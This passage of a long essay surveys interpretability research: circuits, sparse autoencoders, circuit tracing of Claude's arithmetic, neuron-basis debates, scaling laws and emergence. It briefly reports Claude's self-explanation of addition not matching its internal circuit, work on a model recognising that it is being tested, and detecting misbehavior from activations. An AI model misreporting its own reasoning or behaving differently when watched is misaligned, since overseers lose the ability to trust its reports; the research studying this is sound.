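These worst-case results imply that no method is likely to be quick on every network, including networks designed to be hard to analyse, but real networks may be easier. Many scheduling and chip-design problems are also NP-complete, yet programs called SAT solvers can often solve large examples. Adolfi and colleagues show that several of the single-input problems can be translated into a form these solvers accept. They write that hardness "should not paralyze" the field, but they doubt that real networks are much easier, because existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't match the model. That evidence is ambiguous, since the methods may fail because they are crude.

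An explanation also doesn't have to be the smallest circuit. A researcher with a good guess about what a network computes can test it with a few well-chosen changes to the activations, without searching through 10³⁰¹ sets of units.

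## Can a network be explained from its parts, if the parts are well chosen?

People find it easier to guess what a network computes if each part has a recognizable job. Mechanistic interpretability began as a search for parts like that. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues set out the program in a 2020 essay, "Zoom In", based mainly on InceptionV1, a network that classifies pictures. They made three claims, which they described as speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand, and different networks learn similar features and circuits.

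One of their circuits detects cars by combining earlier units that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights from the window unit are positive at the top of the area that the car unit covers and negative at the bottom, and those from the wheel unit are the reverse. A person can read from these weights that the car unit fires when there are windows above and wheels below. Cammarata and others later wrote the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, following their own account of how the learned ones worked. The handmade detectors responded to pictures much as the learned ones did.

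The best argument for explaining a network from its parts is that separate kinds of evidence can support the same account of a part. Researchers can check what makes the part active, which other parts feed it, and what happens when someone changes it. These results could easily disagree, so if they all fit one account, and a person can rebuild the part from that account, the account is unlikely to be just a plausible story.

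But "Zoom In" also described a unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded from such cases that they needed better parts than single units.

### Splitting activations into features

Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron had turned out "not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because so many neurons are polysemantic. If superposition was the reason, the features would lie along directions that cross many neurons, and researchers would need a way to find those directions. Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to copy the first network's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

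f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, f is the list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the copy. Training sets the weights E and D and the constants b and c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss is the error in the copy. The second part adds up the feature strengths, which penalizes using features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

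The earlier example of three features stored in two units shows why this works. When only feature B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with B's arrow among its directions can copy them using one feature of strength 1. If its directions run along the units' axes instead, it needs two features, with strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, or 1.37 in total. Both copies are perfect, but with λ = 0.1 the first has a loss of 0.1 and the second 0.137, so training favors B's arrow.

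The penalty also makes the strengths come out slightly too low. Lowering the strength from 1 to 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the copying error but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

Anthropic first tried this on a language model with a single layer and found features for things like Arabic script and DNA sequences. The model's median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14 for how well a person could interpret it, and the features scored much higher. In 2024, Anthropic researchers artificially strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature affected what the model wrote, rather than only being active when bridges came up.

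### Linking features into a circuit

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers sit between the layers of attention heads and work on one token at a time. Researchers who talk about a language model's neurons usually mean the hidden units of these MLP layers.

Circuit tracing, a method that Anthropic published in 2025, explains one output at a time. It uses a variant of the sparse autoencoder called a transcoder, which learns to predict what an MLP layer will add to the stream from what the layer receives. Roughly, the method works like this:

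1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations.
2. Replace the MLP neurons with transcoder features, and add an error term for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so that the output stays the same.
3. Hold the attention patterns fixed. The contribution of one feature to another is then just its activation times the weight between them.
4. Keep the features that contribute most to the output, and group the ones with similar jobs.
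5. Go back to the original model, weaken or strengthen some of these features, and check that the output changes as the circuit predicts.

Because of the third step, the circuit does not explain why the attention heads selected particular tokens. One attempt to fill this gap, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), also replaces the attention parts of GPT-2 with transcoders. It uses about 10 to 20 active features to describe what each token searches for and what it makes available to other tokens.

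### How a language model added 36 and 59

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the prompt "calc: 36+59=", it answered 95, and they found that it had used two parallel paths to get there.

The first path estimates the rough size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 feed a feature for adding two such numbers, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The second path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for adding two such numbers, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

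Neither path is enough alone, because the first doesn't distinguish 92 from 95 and the second fits 85 and 105 as well. Only 95 ends in 5 and is close to 92, so the two paths together give the exact answer. The features in the middle work like entries in a memorized addition table.

To test the second path, the researchers suppressed the feature for 6 and 9 and switched on the one for 9 and 9. The model then gave an answer ending in 8. They also found the 6-and-9 feature active in text with no visible sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

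When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. But the circuit has no step that carries a 1. The description and the circuit probably differ because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to add by getting better at predicting the answers. MYCIN's trace could not differ from its reasoning in this way, because both came from the same rules.

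This is about as good as explanations of language models get. It covers a real skill, and it held up in an experiment that could have refuted it. But the method is less reliable than this case suggests. Lindsey and colleagues said that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Neurons make a comeback

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder is only an approximate copy, and what it misses may matter. It also takes extra training. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether researchers need the second network.

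Their main task was choosing a verb to match its subject. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder sentences another noun gets in the way, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the parts of Llama 3.1 8B by how much they contributed to the right choice, and 40 other pairs for testing. They kept the top-ranked parts and fixed all the others at their average activation. They then measured

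faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything averaged) ÷ (whole model − everything averaged)

where each term is the model's preference for the right verb. Suppose the whole model has a preference of 4, the circuit alone has 3.8, and the model with everything averaged has 0. Faithfulness is then 0.95. A second score, which they call completeness, uses the same formula with the circuit averaged and the rest left alone. It should be close to 0, because a good circuit leaves nothing outside it that can do the job.

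About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, though the model has some 460,000 for each token. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favored features partly because they measured an MLP layer's output to the residual stream, which already mixes the signals of all the layer's neurons. Circuits measured there had to be about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing. They also used a better estimate of each neuron's contribution, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers at their current values.

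In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that a city is in. Small sets of neurons represented the step from the city to its state, and changing them changed the answer. Anthropic had found the same kind of intermediate step with transcoders. The second network gave no advantage on these two tasks, but both are simple, and the test sentences had the same patterns as the ones used to find the circuits.

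### Are neurons polysemantic or not?

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, changed his mind about much of what he had helped to establish. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. In "Zoom In", a car feature had seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog units, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of units. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

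He also retrained InceptionV1 with design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. The share of interpretable units in the last layer rose from almost zero to 99–100%, with the same network size and training data. When he made the network smaller, its units became more general, so that one unit covered many kinds of car, but they did not start mixing unrelated things.

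Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and roughly estimates that 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He thinks many of the odd cases are neurons that started with one pattern and came to detect related ones during training. One first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

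The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as he acknowledges. Someone who knows the triggers belong to one neuron can probably find a connection between almost any of them. Watching a neuron acquire its triggers one after another is better evidence than a connection somebody thinks of later. It would also help to give raters lists that mix triggers from different neurons and see how often they find "one job" in those.

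In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid part of this problem by asking what a neuron contributes instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also for the Gospel writer John. The two are unrelated, but both times the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented something related to the fact.

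The John neuron shows that these findings contradict little in the older observations. It responds to unrelated inputs, which is what "polysemantic" meant, so it would seem confusing to a researcher who looked only at its inputs, even though its output is simple. The new findings conflict with the conclusion people drew from such neurons, that they are useless as parts. The older studies also examined different models with cruder tools. The single-layer model whose median neuron scored 0 is a poor guide to the neurons of a model with dozens of layers.

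### How many neurons does it take?

In November, Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model that sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others.

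Two weeks later, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) answered with measurements of 23 open models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted the neurons each model needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also points out that Tigges and colleagues did not touch one always-on expert. If that expert is counted, the model in their study keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 8%.

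These numbers fit with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because choosing between "is" and "are" is one small decision, while predicting a token can involve grammar, topic, style and facts. A person could read a list of 200 neurons in an afternoon, but not a list of 286,000. So even if every neuron has a clear function, someone still has to explain how a very large number of them work together.

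### Connections that do no work

Knowing what each part does doesn't guarantee that the connections between parts make sense. Any part that writes to the residual stream can affect any later part that reads from it. The weight between them is the dot product of the direction one writes in and the direction the other reads from. In the triangle example, the dot product of the arrows for A and B is −0.5, so a part that writes B lowers the input to any later part that reads A, even if that effect isn't useful. Researchers call such connections interference weights.

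*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), from Anthropic's interpretability group, found interference weights in a real one-layer language model. The model could complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight makes predictions worse whenever it has any effect, but other paths nearly always outweigh it.

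The researchers measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions, and whether removing it makes them better or worse. A weight's size is a poor predictor of whether it helps, since helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect increased the model's prediction error by 0.01 nats, lowering the probability it gives the right token by about 1% on average. Removing 85% increased the error by 0.1 nats, lowering that probability by about 10%.

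The study began by writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs separately, which turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing 85% of them leaves about 50 million, so the readable version of this tiny model is still 17 times as large as the original. A better choice of features would probably need fewer weights, according to Transformer Circuits Thread.

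Neurons can be clean even if there is interference in the connections. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a typical well-trained model compresses features in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression more because all the layers share it, and compression everywhere would cause too much noise. If this is right, Cammarata is correct about neurons, but that doesn't contradict the theory of superposition, which describes a different part of the network. The idea is attractive, but it rests mostly on reasoning about small artificial models.

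### Different runs, different features

If features are the real parts of a network, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same ones. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this by training autoencoders with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. About 30% of the features matched. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also find features that look interpretable. The usual overall scores for these features can be too similar to those for a trained network's features to distinguish the two.

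The triangle shows one way this can happen. When A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder can reproduce them as A plus B, for a total strength of 2. It can also use a separate feature for "A and B together", whose arrow also has length 1, for a total strength of 1. If the pair is common, the penalty favors the separate feature. Whether the autoencoder has room for that feature depends on how many the researcher allowed, and nothing in the network determines which list of features is right.

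Defenders can reply that lists with different levels of detail may all be useful, just as one map shows countries and another shows provinces. This works for features that split into finer ones, but not for features that appear in one run and have no counterpart in the next. Using neurons as the parts avoids this problem, because a given network has only one set of them. But retraining the network will produce different neurons, so the third claim of "Zoom In", that different networks learn similar features, still needs separate evidence.

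Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether a feature is a direction. He found a single direction that makes a language model do four different tasks when he adds it to the activations at four different strengths. He also found two directions that each produce one task, but whose sum produces an unrelated one. If directions were simply features, adding more of a direction should produce more of the same thing. However, Hewitt searched for directions that would behave like this, so his result shows that a network can respond to a direction in complicated ways, but not that the directions it normally uses work like that. Researchers should still test a feature at several strengths before naming it.

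### Several circuits for one behavior

Circuits have the same problem, as Méloux and colleagues showed when they found 85 sub-networks for exclusive-or. Researchers can rule out some candidates by also testing what happens when they remove the circuit. If two units can each switch on an output alone, either one is a perfectly faithful circuit. But when one is removed, the other still switches on the output, so neither is complete and only the pair passes both tests.

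A circuit with useless extra units also passes both tests, so researchers prefer small circuits as well. Two people may still agree on which units are in a circuit but disagree about what those units do. This is less of a problem for the addition circuit than for the exclusive-or networks. Exclusive-or has only four cases, so if two interpretations fit all four, there are no others to test them on. Addition has many more cases, so an interpretation such as "ends in 6" can be tested on many different sums.

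### What remains unexplained, and what laboratories now want

Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another critic, made the point about scale more bluntly. The news report quotes him as writing that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. That number is hard to check, because there is no agreed unit of understanding. But when Anthropic used transcoders to build a replacement for a smaller model, the replacement without error terms was far from a complete description, picking the same next token as the original only about half the time.

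Some of the main laboratories have stopped trying to explain whole networks from their parts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he had been influenced by Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's internal signs of this awareness and checked whether it behaved worse, which they could do without knowing how the rest of the model worked.

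A year later Anthropic's team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's long-term goal had been to understand models fully by taking them apart, but that it now concentrates on work likely to help within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers urgently need ways to detect misbehavior from their activations.

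These decisions are evidence about how soon the people closest to the work expect a full explanation, but they don't show that one is impossible. Partial knowledge of the parts is already useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) picks out neurons by what they respond to and what they contribute, and uses them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labeled examples. For steering a model's behavior, they worked about as well as methods that need training. Shone and Dunlap also used the neurons to show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge appear to hide it instead.

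### Predicting from the parts alone

An explanation that fits known results could still be wrong, so the best test is to predict new ones. The addition circuit allows a fairly precise prediction. If the rough path gave 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, so the model's answer should be wrong by exactly ten. Such errors should occur in both directions, and also in sums without a carry. A model that used the schoolbook method but sometimes failed to carry would be ten too low, and only in sums with a carry. Researchers could list the sums they expect to go wrong, disturb the rough path slightly, and check the model's answers against the list.

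Tigges and colleagues have made some progress in explaining single neurons. They had AI agents experiment on a neuron and write a short description of it, then gave only the description to another model. That model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easier test, since a neuron for Colorado, for example, will hardly ever fire in a random passage. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations that the model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The descriptions could also be used to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

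The next step would be to replace thousands of neurons at once with guesses from their descriptions, and check whether the model still gives the same answers. Small errors in each neuron might cancel out, or they might add up until the model stops working. The test should also use prompts that differ from the texts used to write the descriptions. testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the original reasons for this research was to anticipate harmful behavior in situations nobody had tried. If each description is accurate by itself but the rebuilt model fails on these new prompts, the explanation must be missing something about how the neurons act together.

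## Do networks follow simpler laws at a larger scale?

The air in a bicycle pump also has a huge number of parts acting together, but we can predict how hard the pump will be to push without describing each molecule. The pressure comes from molecules hitting the walls, and the temperature measures their average energy of motion. If the volume halves and the temperature stays the same, the molecules hit the walls twice as often and the pressure doubles.

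Two pumps that hold the same amount of air at the same volume and temperature have the same pressure, although their molecules are in different places. Knowing where every molecule is would not improve a prediction of the pressure. Philosophers say that the large-scale quantities "screen off" the details. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, adds that people can also control the parts by changing a large-scale quantity. For example, slowly pushing a piston into an insulated cylinder raises the average energy of the molecules.

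Smolensky doubted that averages would help with networks, because a network's knowledge lies in the differences between its weights. One way around this is to look for laws about how networks learn rather than what they have learned, because training changes all the weights by the same rule even though they end up different.

### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory of this kind and call it "learning mechanics". It would predict coarse statistics, such as a network's average error, from a mathematical description of training. They argue that the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Researchers know the network's design, the data, the measure of error and the rule for changing the weights, and they can record every weight at every step, but all of these interact in complicated ways.

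They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible:

1. Mathematicians can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn.
2. Networks often become simpler to describe as their layers become infinitely wide, much as the gas law is exact only for infinitely many particles but works well for real gases.
3. Some large-scale measurements follow simple formulas.
4. Researchers can work out how to adjust the settings of training. Engineers can choose a learning rate on a cheap, narrow network and use it on a much wider one, if they scale the other settings correctly.
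5. Different networks often behave alike. Image generators with different designs, for example, produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The fourth is already useful. The fifth is less certain, because whether two networks have similar representations depends on how researchers measure similarity.

One of the simple formulas describes curvature, or how steeply the error rises on either side of a weight's best value. When researchers train real networks on all the data at once, the greatest curvature typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. A short calculation shows why 2/η is the limit. Suppose the error is ½sw², where w is the weight's distance from its best value and s is the curvature. A training step changes w to (1 − ηs)w, so if s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further from the best value than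 it started. Other work explains what holds the curvature near 2/η, but nobody has fully explained why it rises in the first place.

### A network whose learning can be calculated

A deep linear network has several layers that only multiply and add. It can compute no more than a single linear layer, but it learns differently because its output depends on products of weights. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, with suitable starting weights and standardized inputs, the learning splits into separate patterns called modes. Each mode has a strength s in the data, which the network has to learn.

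With two layers, each mode behaves like a chain of two weights, a and b, whose product u should grow until it equals s. The error is ½(s − u)². Training changes a at the rate b(s − u) and b at the rate a(s − u). If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

Learning is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and slows down again as u approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time at which u reaches half of s:

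halfway time = ln(s/u₀ − 1) ÷ 2s

where u₀ is the starting value. With u₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 is halfway at time 0.75 and a mode of strength 1 at time 2.30. When the stronger mode is halfway, the weaker one has reached only 0.04. In a single-layer network, u would change at the rate s − u, and both modes would be halfway at about 0.69. The network therefore learns the stronger pattern first because it has more than one layer.

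This is a good example of a large-scale description. A network with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs has 20,000 weights, but we can predict how its answers change from at most 100 mode strengths. The exact solution needs convenient starting weights and works only for linear networks. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, but researchers have solved only special cases of nonlinear learning and have no general theory.

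### A law for average error

The best-known large-scale laws for language models are scaling laws, which predict a model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted this formula:

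L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the error added by the model's limited size and the limited training data.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla. It was a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher but was trained on nearly five times as many tokens. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the two models needed about the same amount of computation.

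| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, 2022 formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Predicted loss, corrected formula | 2.00 | 1.97 |

Chinchilla loses a little by being smaller and gains more from the extra data. It did beat Gopher, as predicted.

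The last row uses a correction from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colors of the dots in a published graph, and found that the 2022 formula did not fit them well. One reason was rounding. Shortening an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 adds about 13% to the last term for a typical data set. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is

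L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The correction halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage and brings the formula into line with the paper's practical advice. The 2022 formula implied that a model like Chinchilla should have about 70 training tokens per parameter. The corrected one gives about 20, which matches Chinchilla's actual ratio and the results of the paper's two other methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) later used the same graph to confirm that model size and data should grow together, but found that the original estimate of how they should grow was more than forty times too precise.

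Predicting the performance of much larger models is harder than describing models already trained. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula only to the runs in the original data that used less computing power. Its predictions for runs with up to 50 times as much computing power were noticeably worse. Their own formula, which also accounts for how much text the model processes before each weight update, did better in their experiments.

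In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other formulas of the Chinchilla type that matched four published data sets at least as well as the standard fit. They then extrapolated these formulas to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. The resulting estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Poor fitting caused some of this difference, but in an artificial example, estimates from two formulas that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

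Nobody can yet derive the exponents in a scaling law from the training data and the design of a realistic network, as physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules. Simon and colleagues point out that Boyle and Kepler found their laws before anyone could explain them. That is a fair reason for optimism, but without an explanation, it is hard to know how far a scaling law will hold beyond the measurements it was fitted to.

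### What the average leaves out

Even an exact formula for the loss would give only one number for all text. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested Chinchilla and Gopher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla's average was more than seven percentage points higher. It beat Gopher by 70% to 56% in anatomy, but only by 51% to 49% in college computer science. It did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and econometrics (39% against 43%). Some of these lower scores may be due to chance, since the college mathematics test has only 100 questions. The formula has no term for subjects, so it couldn't have predicted any of these differences.

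Rare behavior has even less effect on the average loss. Suppose one token in a million decides whether a model does something dangerous, and the model's loss on those tokens rises by 5, a very large change. The average loss rises by only 0.000005. Chinchilla's predicted advantage in loss over Gopher is thousands of times larger.

### Sudden jumps in ability

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called these abilities "emergent". Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Scaling laws for the loss had not predicted such jumps.

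Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that many jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose an answer has four digits and counts as correct only if all four are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a fraction p⁴ of the sums right. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then mean that p is about 32%, 53% and 95%. On this assumption, accuracy on single digits rose by 21 points when the model roughly doubled in size and by 42 points when it grew 13-fold, so the improvement was not sudden. The comparison also includes no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so we can't see whether the change was gradual.

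Schaeffer explains how steady progress can look like a jump, although other researchers doubt that this explanation covers every case. A score that counts only whole answers is still valid, because someone who needs correct sums needs the whole answer to be right. A smoother score helps them only if it lets them predict when a model will become reliable.

Krakauer and colleagues think a jump is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. The flow of a fluid is emergent because a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, can replace a description of every molecule, whether or not anything changes abruptly. A computer program may suddenly start working when someone adds the last missing piece, but nothing has emerged. They would call an ability of a language model emergent only if researchers can find new variables inside the model, far fewer than its weights and activations, that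 explain the behavior and make the remaining details unnecessary for explaining it. This is almost the reverse of weak emergence, which requires that no shortcut exist.

Some researchers apply a stricter standard to networks than to gases because training adjusts every part of a network separately to fit complicated data. The data may therefore have, in effect, programmed a new ability into the network piece by piece. Researchers can't rule this out from good answers alone, so they have to examine the network's internal workings.

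The deep linear network passes this test. It has far fewer mode strengths than weights, the mode strengths predict its behavior, and each one rises rapidly after a slow start. The evidence about language models is less complete. The addition circuit in Claude combines the rough size of the sum with its last digit, and these two quantities could be variables of the right kind. But the researchers studied one model after it was trained, so their work doesn't show whether models start to add correctly when these quantities appear.

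A transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, which needs only 64 quantities, one for each square. Krakauer and colleagues consider this a possible case of emergence, but they think the evidence that the model relies on the representation is weak. Another study described the model's method as a large "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb. One could test for screening off by giving the model different sequences of moves that lead to the same position with the same player to move. If the board representation explains the model's predictions, those predictions should be the same for every sequence.

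### Starting from the top

If a few large-scale variables matter most, researchers could look for them directly instead of building up from neurons, as Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend in their AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes about a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could describe everything a model does, nobody would need such a large model.

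Hendrycks and Hiscott favor representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. A researcher might run a model on many pairs of prompts, one calling for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one, and take the average difference in its activations. The researcher can then monitor, strengthen or suppress the resulting pattern without knowing which circuits produce it. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, such methods have made models more honest and harder to attack, and have removed some dangerous knowledge.

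Their main evidence that organization matters more than individual parts is that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. This shows that many parts are dispensable, but not that all of them are. Qin and colleagues found three neurons that a 70-billion-parameter model could not do without, whereas a gas does not depend on any three of its molecules. A part can also matter even when removing it does little damage, because other parts can compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair.

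Hendrycks and Hiscott argue more convincingly that any explanation short enough to understand has to leave out a lot, and that a large-scale law can be useful without being complete. But they also warn that short explanations miss the unusual cases, where the risks often are. This warning applies to their own method too, because a pattern that distinguishes honest from dishonest answers on ordinary prompts may stop doing so in a situation the researcher never tried.

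### When a large-scale law fails

The gas law itself can fail abruptly. It predicts that steam at ordinary pressure will shrink smoothly as it cools, but at 100°C it turns into water. This change can't be predicted from the law, but physicists can explain it because they know that molecules attract one another, which the law doesn't take into account.

McKenzie describes a similar failure in a model of social behavior by the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud. Each person in the model makes a choice, such as whether to trust others, based on personal inclination, a public incentive and what other people do. If people imitate each other only a little, overall trust rises and falls smoothly with the incentive. If they imitate each other a lot, trust stays high while the incentive falls, and then collapses. It returns only when the incentive has risen well above the level at which trust collapsed.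 A smooth curve fitted only to data from the years of high trust could match that data very accurately and still fail to predict the collapse.

Nobody has shown that language models behave like this, but the example shows why a good record under familiar conditions isn't enough. *the limited upside of interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is a little more hopeful, arguing that large-scale models have a realistic chance of making reliable but limited predictions in new conditions. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will also fail in some cases, and want the theory to state where.

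Finding those limits may require knowledge of the parts. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They relate this division to Marr's levels. They expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to help each other. We can't learn what a feature means from a law about average error, but a theory of learning might explain why the feature formed and when it will be stable.

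### Predicting more than averages

Researchers could test how much a model's size and amount of training tell us about its behavior once we know its loss. By the corrected formula, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on about 630 billion tokens would have the same loss as Gopher. Researchers could train many such pairs on the same kind of text, each with a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer. If the loss is the only large-scale quantity that matters, the two models in each pair should have the same abilities and flaws. If one answers factual questions better and the other follows instructions better, researchers will need at least one more quantity to describe them.

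A harder test would be to measure these quantities in small models and use them to predict something specific about a larger model before anyone trains it. The prediction might be how often the larger model will break a rule it has been told to follow, in situations unlike those used to develop the law. The law adds something only if its prediction is more accurate than one made by extending the trend in rule-breaking from the smaller models.

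Networks could fail this test and still have large-scale laws. McKenzie notes that physicists have discovered most new states of matter by accident, although they understand the underlying materials much better than anyone understands a language model. But if the laws predict only averages, they will help developers decide how large a model to train and on how much data, not whether the finished model is safe to use.

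## What counts as explaining a network?

A network that behaves like a person can be as hard to understand as the person. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of human thinking nor simulations of such theories, although they can help researchers develop a theory. Suppose someone trains a network to read words aloud, and it makes the same mistakes as people. Until somebody works out why, psychologists have to explain the network as well as the people.

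Mark Seidenberg, who had built a reading network with James McClelland, took a more hopeful view in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993). He thought that a small set of general connectionist principles could explain behavior in many areas, not just describe it. Goldsmith's *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998) lists some of the claims behind the reading network. Psychologists had traditionally assumed that readers use one process for words that follow pronunciation rules and another for exceptions such as "pint". Seidenberg and McClelland claimed that a single process handles both, along with invented words, and needs no stored list of words. Researchers can test this claim on human readers without knowing the network's weights.

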